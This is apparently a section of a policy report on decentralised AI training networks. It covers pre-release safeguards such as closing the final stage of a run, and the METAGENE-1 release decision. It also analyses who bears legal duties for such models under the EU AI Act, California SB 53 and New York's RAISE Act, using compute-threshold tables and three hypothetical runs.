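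The operator's staff, contributors and token holders all have reasons to continue the run. A few outside testers with no tokens would be a better choice to decide whether it continues, as long as the people who can halt it have agreed to obey them. The rule should also specify what happens if the testers don't answer. The safer default is to pause training until they approve the next stretch. On Psyche, Nous could in principle program the coordinator to stay in its waiting phase until an approval arrived.

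Contributors keep the version of the model that triggers the rule, so the rule is meant to trigger before training produces a version the operator would regret sharing.

### Closing the last part of a run

An operator can open most of a run to strangers and keep the end for a trusted group. The group takes the last shared checkpoint and finishes training on its own machines, so the finished model has a pre-release window. How much protection this gives depends on when the run closes to strangers. The table applies this to Covenant-72B, assuming five trusted participants who each train at the speed of the main run.

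| Last version that strangers receive | Its MMLU score | Text left for the trusted group | Time for five participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second public checkpoint | 47.5% | About 680 billion tokens | About five months |
| Just before the final change of data | 62.5% | 14.2 billion tokens | Three to four days |
| Finished base model (what the team did) | 67.1% | 14.8 billion tokens of chat training | About four days |

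Closing the run before the final change of data gives little protection. A small group could have done the remaining work in a few days, and the team could have kept the last 4.6 points on MMLU private until it had tested the result. But, as with the chat training, a single contributor with comparable data could repeat that work in less than three weeks, and much material of this kind is public. Closing earlier gives real protection, because few outsiders could repeat five months of work by five participants. However, strangers then contribute less than half of the training, which defeats much of the purpose of opening the run.

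A milder option is to let contributors train with the current weights and delay only the public checkpoints. A month's delay would keep the newest versions from casual downloaders and leave time to warn people about a fault. In a permissionless run, though, anyone with the required hardware can get the newest version by joining. The delay would mostly keep out people without that hardware, including many independent researchers who might find a problem. The operator could give those researchers early copies.

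Casper and colleagues list staged release among the main safeguards for open-weight models. Delaying release is more useful in a whitelisted run than in a permissionless one, because whitelisted participants can sign a promise to keep the weights private. A network that splits the model so that no contributor can extract it could also keep the weights private during a delay, without knowing who its contributors are.

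### How the METAGENE-1 team reasoned about release

METAGENE-1 is a 7-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences, built by the University of Southern California, Prime Intellect and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that monitors sewage for signs of new epidemics. The team trained it on over 1.5 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from samples of American wastewater, using four servers with eight processors each (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, *METAGENE-1*, 2025). No outsiders took part in the training, so the team had time to decide about release while only it held the weights. Its argument for publishing them is still relevant to open networks, because the team could have made nearly all of that argument before training began.

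The team recognised that such models, especially larger ones, could help someone design a new pathogen, but judged the risk from this one to be minimal because of its design. The model was no larger than the biggest open models of its kind. It accepts only genetic sequences as input, so nobody can give it complicated instructions. It learned from fragments of 100 to 300 base pairs and takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so it is better suited to recognising short pieces of DNA than to writing long ones. The team weighed the risk against the benefit of spotting epidemics early.

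These arguments are reasonable, but the team measured the benefits carefully and reports no test of misuse. On a test of telling human pathogens from other material, METAGENE-1 scored 93 out of 100, and the best rival scored 88. The limits of the design are also looser than they sound. A token covers about 4.6 base pairs on average, so 512 tokens hold roughly 2,300, several times the length of the training fragments. The team's own experiments also show that a small amount of fine-tuning adapts the model to tasks it was not built for. It came first on 13 of 28 tests drawn mostly from other kinds of genetic data. This weakens the argument that a model built for detection will remain a detection model, though it doesn't show that anyone could make it design a pathogen.

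Liu and colleagues committed to evaluating more capable successors thoroughly for misuse before releasing them. If they trained a successor in a permissionless data-parallel run, they could keep that commitment only by evaluating a smaller model or the design alone before the run began.

The companies that run training networks have rarely published an assessment of what a model might be able to do before training it. Nous's announcement of its new Psyche runs names six collections of training text, which lets outsiders inspect the data in advance, but it contains no such assessment. Neither report by Lidin and colleagues contains one for Covenant AI's runs. At Pluralis, Long has written about the dangers of his approach in general, rather than those of a particular model. The nearest example is Prime Intellect's part in METAGENE-1, but that model came from a private cluster. Any of the four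 companies may have assessed its runs privately or published an assessment elsewhere.

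## Whom the law treats as responsible for a release

Regulators need a particular person or organisation to enforce a rule against. For a model trained in private, that is usually the company that trained and released it. In a training network, one company may choose the data, hundreds of strangers may do the computing, and a foundation may own the page where the weights are published. Laws in the European Union, California and New York could apply to such a model. Each law places its duties on a "provider" or "developer", and the most demanding duties apply only to models trained with more computing than any training network is known to have used.

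### The provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. *Article 3*, a page from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether it charges for the model or gives it away.

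Someone who only supplies computing power is unlikely to be a provider, because the model appears under someone else's name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover models that a consortium has different people or organisations develop for it and then places on the market. The provider of such a model is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself.

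For the Commission, the provider is the person or organisation that coordinates the project. Psyche's coordinator can't be a provider because it is a program on a blockchain. The most likely provider of Consilience is Nous Research, which set up the run and chose the model and data. The Psyche Foundation is also a candidate, because the checkpoints appeared on its Hugging Face account. Covenant-72B is a simpler case, because Covenant AI both organised the run and published the results. Hugging Face is not the provider of either model, because the Commission assigns that role to whoever develops and uploads a model, not to the host.

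A provider's location doesn't matter if the provider places the model on the EU market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but none of the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, alters who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. Most concern other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems.

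### When a checkpoint is on the market

A provider places a model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository for direct download, with no exception for unfinished models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they are placed on the market. The exclusion therefore probably doesn't cover an intermediate checkpoint that anyone can download, even if the operator considers it a development version.

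The Commission also treats every version a provider makes during development as the same model, with a lifecycle that begins at the start of the main pre-training run. On this reading, publishing the first capable checkpoint places the model on the market, and the finished version is an update. Covenant-72B would then have been legally released in autumn 2025, months before the team presented the finished model.

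A very early checkpoint may be too weak to count as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ calculations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B passed the compute threshold after about 229 billion tokens, a fifth of its training. Its second public checkpoint, at 420 billion tokens, had used about 1.8 × 10²³ calculations. The test allows exceptions in both directions. Consilience used almost three times the threshold, but Nous could argue that a model that scores no better than chance on MMLU is not competent at a wide range of tasks.

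It is unclear whether a model reaches the market even earlier, when the network sends it to contributors. The Act covers free supply "for distribution or use", and a contributor in France who receives the full weights can use them for anything. The closest of the Commission's examples is copying a model onto a customer's machines. But contributors are more like suppliers than customers, and they receive the weights to work on them. If a court accepted the comparison anyway, a data-parallel network with participants in the EU could place its model on the market without posting a public checkpoint.

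The commercial activity requirement might exempt some projects. A university group that gives away a research model has a reasonable case for exemption. The case is weaker for a company that uses the model to promote its network, or for a project that pays contributors in tokens they can sell.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Covenant-72B started training in September 2025, so the extension does not apply to it. For Consilience, the deadline depends on when the first capable checkpoint went online. If that was before 2 August 2025, the 2027 deadline would also apply to all later versions, because the Commission counts them as the same model.

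### What a provider must do below the systemic-risk threshold

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and companies that want to build on it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models don't have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and the licence must let people use, change and share the model without paying.

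Covenant-72B's Apache 2.0 licence appears to meet the licence condition. If the team also published enough information about the model, the Act left the team with two duties, neither of which involves testing for dangerous abilities. The exemption favours networks that give up control of their weights. A network like the one Long proposes, where users need a credential and nobody can download the model, would not qualify because its weights are not public. It would have more paperwork than Covenant AI, but it could still withdraw its model.

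A provider may ask users to verify their identity for security reasons and still qualify for the exemption. But the European Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment if the provider uses the data for anything other than security. The Commission also accepts narrow licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, so an operator can restrict some uses and keep the exemption.

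### Systemic risk and the computing thresholds

Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. The Act presumes that a model's abilities reach this level if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law on advanced models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

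The next table applies the rule of thumb for training, C ≈ 6ND, and leaves out post-training.

| Run | Calculations | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-13B | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience, as tested | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% | 0.5% |
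| Consilience, as planned | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% | 4.8% |

Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much training compute to reach the EU threshold. Consilience would have come much closer if Nous had finished it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, though neither of these two comes near that level. The Commission can also change the threshold, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

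An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among contributors. When someone creates a model by averaging or merging weights, the European Commission counts the computing used to produce every set of weights involved. It also counts the computing used to generate training data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. For a run like INTELLECT-2, the total would include the computing contributors used to produce answers to problems, even though they never changed the weights.

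Total training compute may be harder to measure in an open network than in a data centre. Providers may use any method, but the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Lidin and colleagues knew the token count of their 1.2-billion-parameter run only as a range, and even the middle of that range could be wrong by a third. An error that large didn't matter for such a small model, but it would for one close to the threshold.

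### Duties that begin before training

The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view starts with the main pre-training run.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before training starts, because they have to plan it in advance. This timing suits permissionless networks better than a rule that applies only on release, since the operator can still cancel the run before strangers receive anything useful. The provider can argue in the notice that the model will not be among the most advanced. Promises of safeguards don't count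 toward that argument, though they can help the provider meet its other duties.

The duty to protect the model is hard to reconcile with a permissionless data-parallel run because, even if the operator defends its storage against hackers, it sends the complete weights to anyone with suitable hardware. The operator could argue that planned sharing is not theft, and the Act does allow developers to publish the weights of models with systemic risk. But the operator would have to assess the risk of each version before contributors received it, or rely on a forecast made before the run.

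Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they place the model on the market. Providers of smaller models may sign up to these commitments too. An operator like Covenant AI could therefore promise a risk assessment that the Act doesn't require of it, but it would have to finish the assessment before posting the first capable checkpoint.

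Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order recalls and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is large relative to these companies' funding, since Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Prime Intellect had raised $20 million from investors and Pluralis $7.6 million. A recall would achieve less than a fine, because contributors and downloaders would keep their copies.

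*Apertus*, a family of open models from Switzerland, shows how a large group can meet such rules. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which more than a hundred people worked on. Two universities and a national supercomputing centre lead the project. They released the first version in 2025 with intermediate checkpoints and documents that follow the EU's template. Before releasing version 1.5, the team tested it by hand for help with weapons and hacking, among other risks. By the same estimate as in the table, pre-training the larger version 1.5 model took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ calculations in total, more than any of the networks' runs but still below the EU threshold. Because named institutions were in charge and the training ran on a supercomputer, the team could finish its tests while only it held the weights.

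### Post-training someone else's model

A network that starts from a public model may have no duties as a provider, even if the result is much more capable. The European Commission says that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

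If a network improved a public model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, it would normally become a provider only if it used more than a third as many, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is about seven times the total for Covenant-72B. A smaller run could still add a dangerous ability. Moonshot's post-training made Kimi K3 far better at hacking. Because Moonshot made the versions before and after post-training, the Commission would treat them as the same model and Moonshot would remain responsible. An unrelated network that made the same improvement with less than a third of the original computing would normally not have become a provider.

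This is a serious gap, because post-training is the networks' quickest way to produce a model worth testing. The Commission chose the test to spare people who make small changes. It expects few modifications to exceed the limit for now and says it may change its approach. A test based on what the modified model can do would catch more dangerous cases, but small developers would have to pay for evaluations to find out whether the rule applied to them.

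The same test applies to contributors who continue training on their own. Repeating the Covenant team's chat training on the finished base model would take about 1.3% of the compute used to train that model, so someone who did this would not become a provider. Someone who took the checkpoint at 420 billion tokens and trained it on the remaining 680 billion would use 1.6 times the compute that produced the checkpoint, and would become the provider of the resulting model if they placed it on the EU market.

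### The developer in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained such a model or "initiated the training", and who has used or intends to use that much computing power (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws unrelated to Pluralis's network).

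The word "initiated" probably covers a run operator, even if strangers do most of the training. It is less clear whether an operator "uses" the computing power of machines it doesn't own. Suppose an operator starts a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations and supplies 56% of the computing, the estimated share for Pluralis-8B. Its own machines would perform 8.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, below the threshold. If directing the other machines counts as using them, the operator is covered. The opposite reading would let a developer avoid the law by spreading a run across machines with enough different owners, so a court would have good reason to reject it.

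Individual contributors are unlikely to qualify. If 100 people shared a run of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations equally, each would supply 2% of the threshold.

Before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of one, a frontier developer must publish a short report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, and the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe how far outside testers were involved. It must also publish and follow a safety framework covering how it protects unreleased weights and reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model.

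Unlike the EU, California specifies that a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation. Sending weights to contributors for training therefore probably requires no report, even if those contributors can also use the model for other purposes. Posting a checkpoint publicly is more likely to count as deployment. Nous could argue that Psyche uploads checkpoints mainly so that newcomers can join a run, but that argument is weaker if the operator also advertises the checkpoints to other users.

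This exclusion makes sense for an ordinary laboratory that shares a model with a testing company under contract, but in a permissionless run it lets strangers obtain the weights before the operator has published anything about the model's risks. The framework on unreleased weights might partly address this, but it covers only operators with more than $500 million in revenue. Kryś and colleagues put the combined funding of six leading startups in this field at about $145 million in 2025. Funding isn't revenue, but these companies were probably far below the limit. Large contributors' revenue wouldn't normally count toward an operator's total, because the law combines companies' revenue only when one controls the other or both are under common control.

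California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and require new legislation. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether the law's definitions need updating, taking into account whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them. A clear rule on whether contributors' computing counts toward an operator's total would help them tell.

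New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes two levels of duties, with the heavier level for large developers, who must publish and follow a framework for managing risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

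New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A permissionless network that doesn't check locations could easily have contributors in New York, and someone might argue that it develops its model there. The summary describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. Read literally, that is a worse fit than California's wording for an operator who only organises the training. New York's Department of Financial Services can issue detailed rules, which could settle both points.

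### Three imagined runs

The three runs compared here are all permissionless and data-parallel. Each has 100 equal contributors, some of them in the EU, and takes 5 × 10²³ calculations, about as many as Covenant-72B. In each run, capable checkpoints are posted during training under an open-source licence.

In one case, a company chooses the data, starts the run and publishes the model under its own name. Under EU law, the company is almost certainly the provider, and its contributors are not. It needs a copyright policy and a training summary by the time it posts its first capable checkpoint. The state laws don't apply. If the run were 400 times larger, at 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, the company would have to notify the European Commission before training and assess the model's risks throughout. In California, it would need only the short report at deployment if its revenue was below $500 million.

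The company might try to avoid the EU rules by forbidding use of its model in the EU. The European Commission accepts a clear exclusion in some cases. If another company then built the model into a product for the EU market, the second company would become the model's provider. But a licence that bans use in the EU isn't open-source under the Act. A network that sends weights to people in the EU would also have trouble showing that it had excluded them.

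Another run belongs to a non-profit foundation, which pays programmers to write a blockchain contract, starts the run and permanently gives up the key that would let it change the contract. Contributors upload checkpoints to the foundation's page. The foundation is still the most likely provider, because it had the model developed and the model appears under its name. It could claim that it isn't engaged in a commercial activity, which would be more convincing if it had no tokens to sell and no company behind it. If the run were larger, California's definition would probably cover the foundation because it initiated the training.

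Giving up the key doesn't remove the foundation's legal duties, but it limits its ability to carry them out. If the Commission ordered a recall, the foundation could delete its page and ask contributors to stop, but the contract would keep running. A foundation that expects to have such duties should therefore keep some way to halt the run, even though its supporters may have wanted to eliminate that kind of control.

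The last run has no identifiable operator. Someone publishes the software anonymously, participants vote on the data, and several of them post copies of the weights under a name that nobody owns. The person who started the run may still be a developer or provider in law, since anonymity isn't an exemption. If nobody coordinates the project, the group itself could be the provider under the Commission's guidelines. But a regulator would have no address to write to and no turnover on which to base a fine.

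The participant who first uploads the model is the easiest to find but may not be the provider, because they did 1% of the training and might not present the model as their own. A business that builds the model into a product would have duties for the product, but it wouldn't automatically take over the duties for the model, because the Commission normally leaves those with whoever developed it. In practice, regulators would probably have to work through hosting sites, businesses that use the model and the owners of large groups of processors.

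California would also have trouble applying SB 53 to the anonymous run at 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. No single contributor would have supplied enough computing power to qualify as a frontier developer, and the person who initiated the training would be unknown. The state could add up the contributions if it showed that the participants acted as one organisation, but the law has no special rule for that.

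### Whether decentralisation removes accountability

Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network might train or run a model with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". If a single developer instead divided a large run among cloud providers, the EU's counting rules would include every part of it, so the developer would still have to notify the Commission. A developer who failed to do so would be hard to detect.

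Cloud providers might notice that a group of machines keeps exchanging data with the same outside addresses, but they would have to share information with each other to see the whole training run. Kryś and colleagues think a developer could disguise the pattern by lengthening the time between exchanges. Identity checks on cloud customers would help, but Kryś and colleagues thought in 2025 that work on these checks was too slow.

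All the main networks so far have had an identifiable operator. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis announced their runs and published under their own brands. Staying visible helps them attract investors and contributors. So few duties applied to the runs in the table mainly because the runs used too little computing, not because it was unclear whom to hold responsible.

An operator's name is less useful if the operator can leave, as Covenant AI left its subnet on Bittensor. A new model trained there from scratch would have a new provider, so Covenant AI would not be responsible for it merely because it had founded the subnet. The number of training tokens at which a model with N weights reaches the EU threshold is

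$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6N}$$

The model planned for that subnet would have about a trillion weights. If it used all of them for every token, it would reach the threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens, roughly one and a half times as many as Covenant-72B used. Whoever starts that run would have to calculate this beforehand and, if the plan exceeds the threshold, give the Commission a name.
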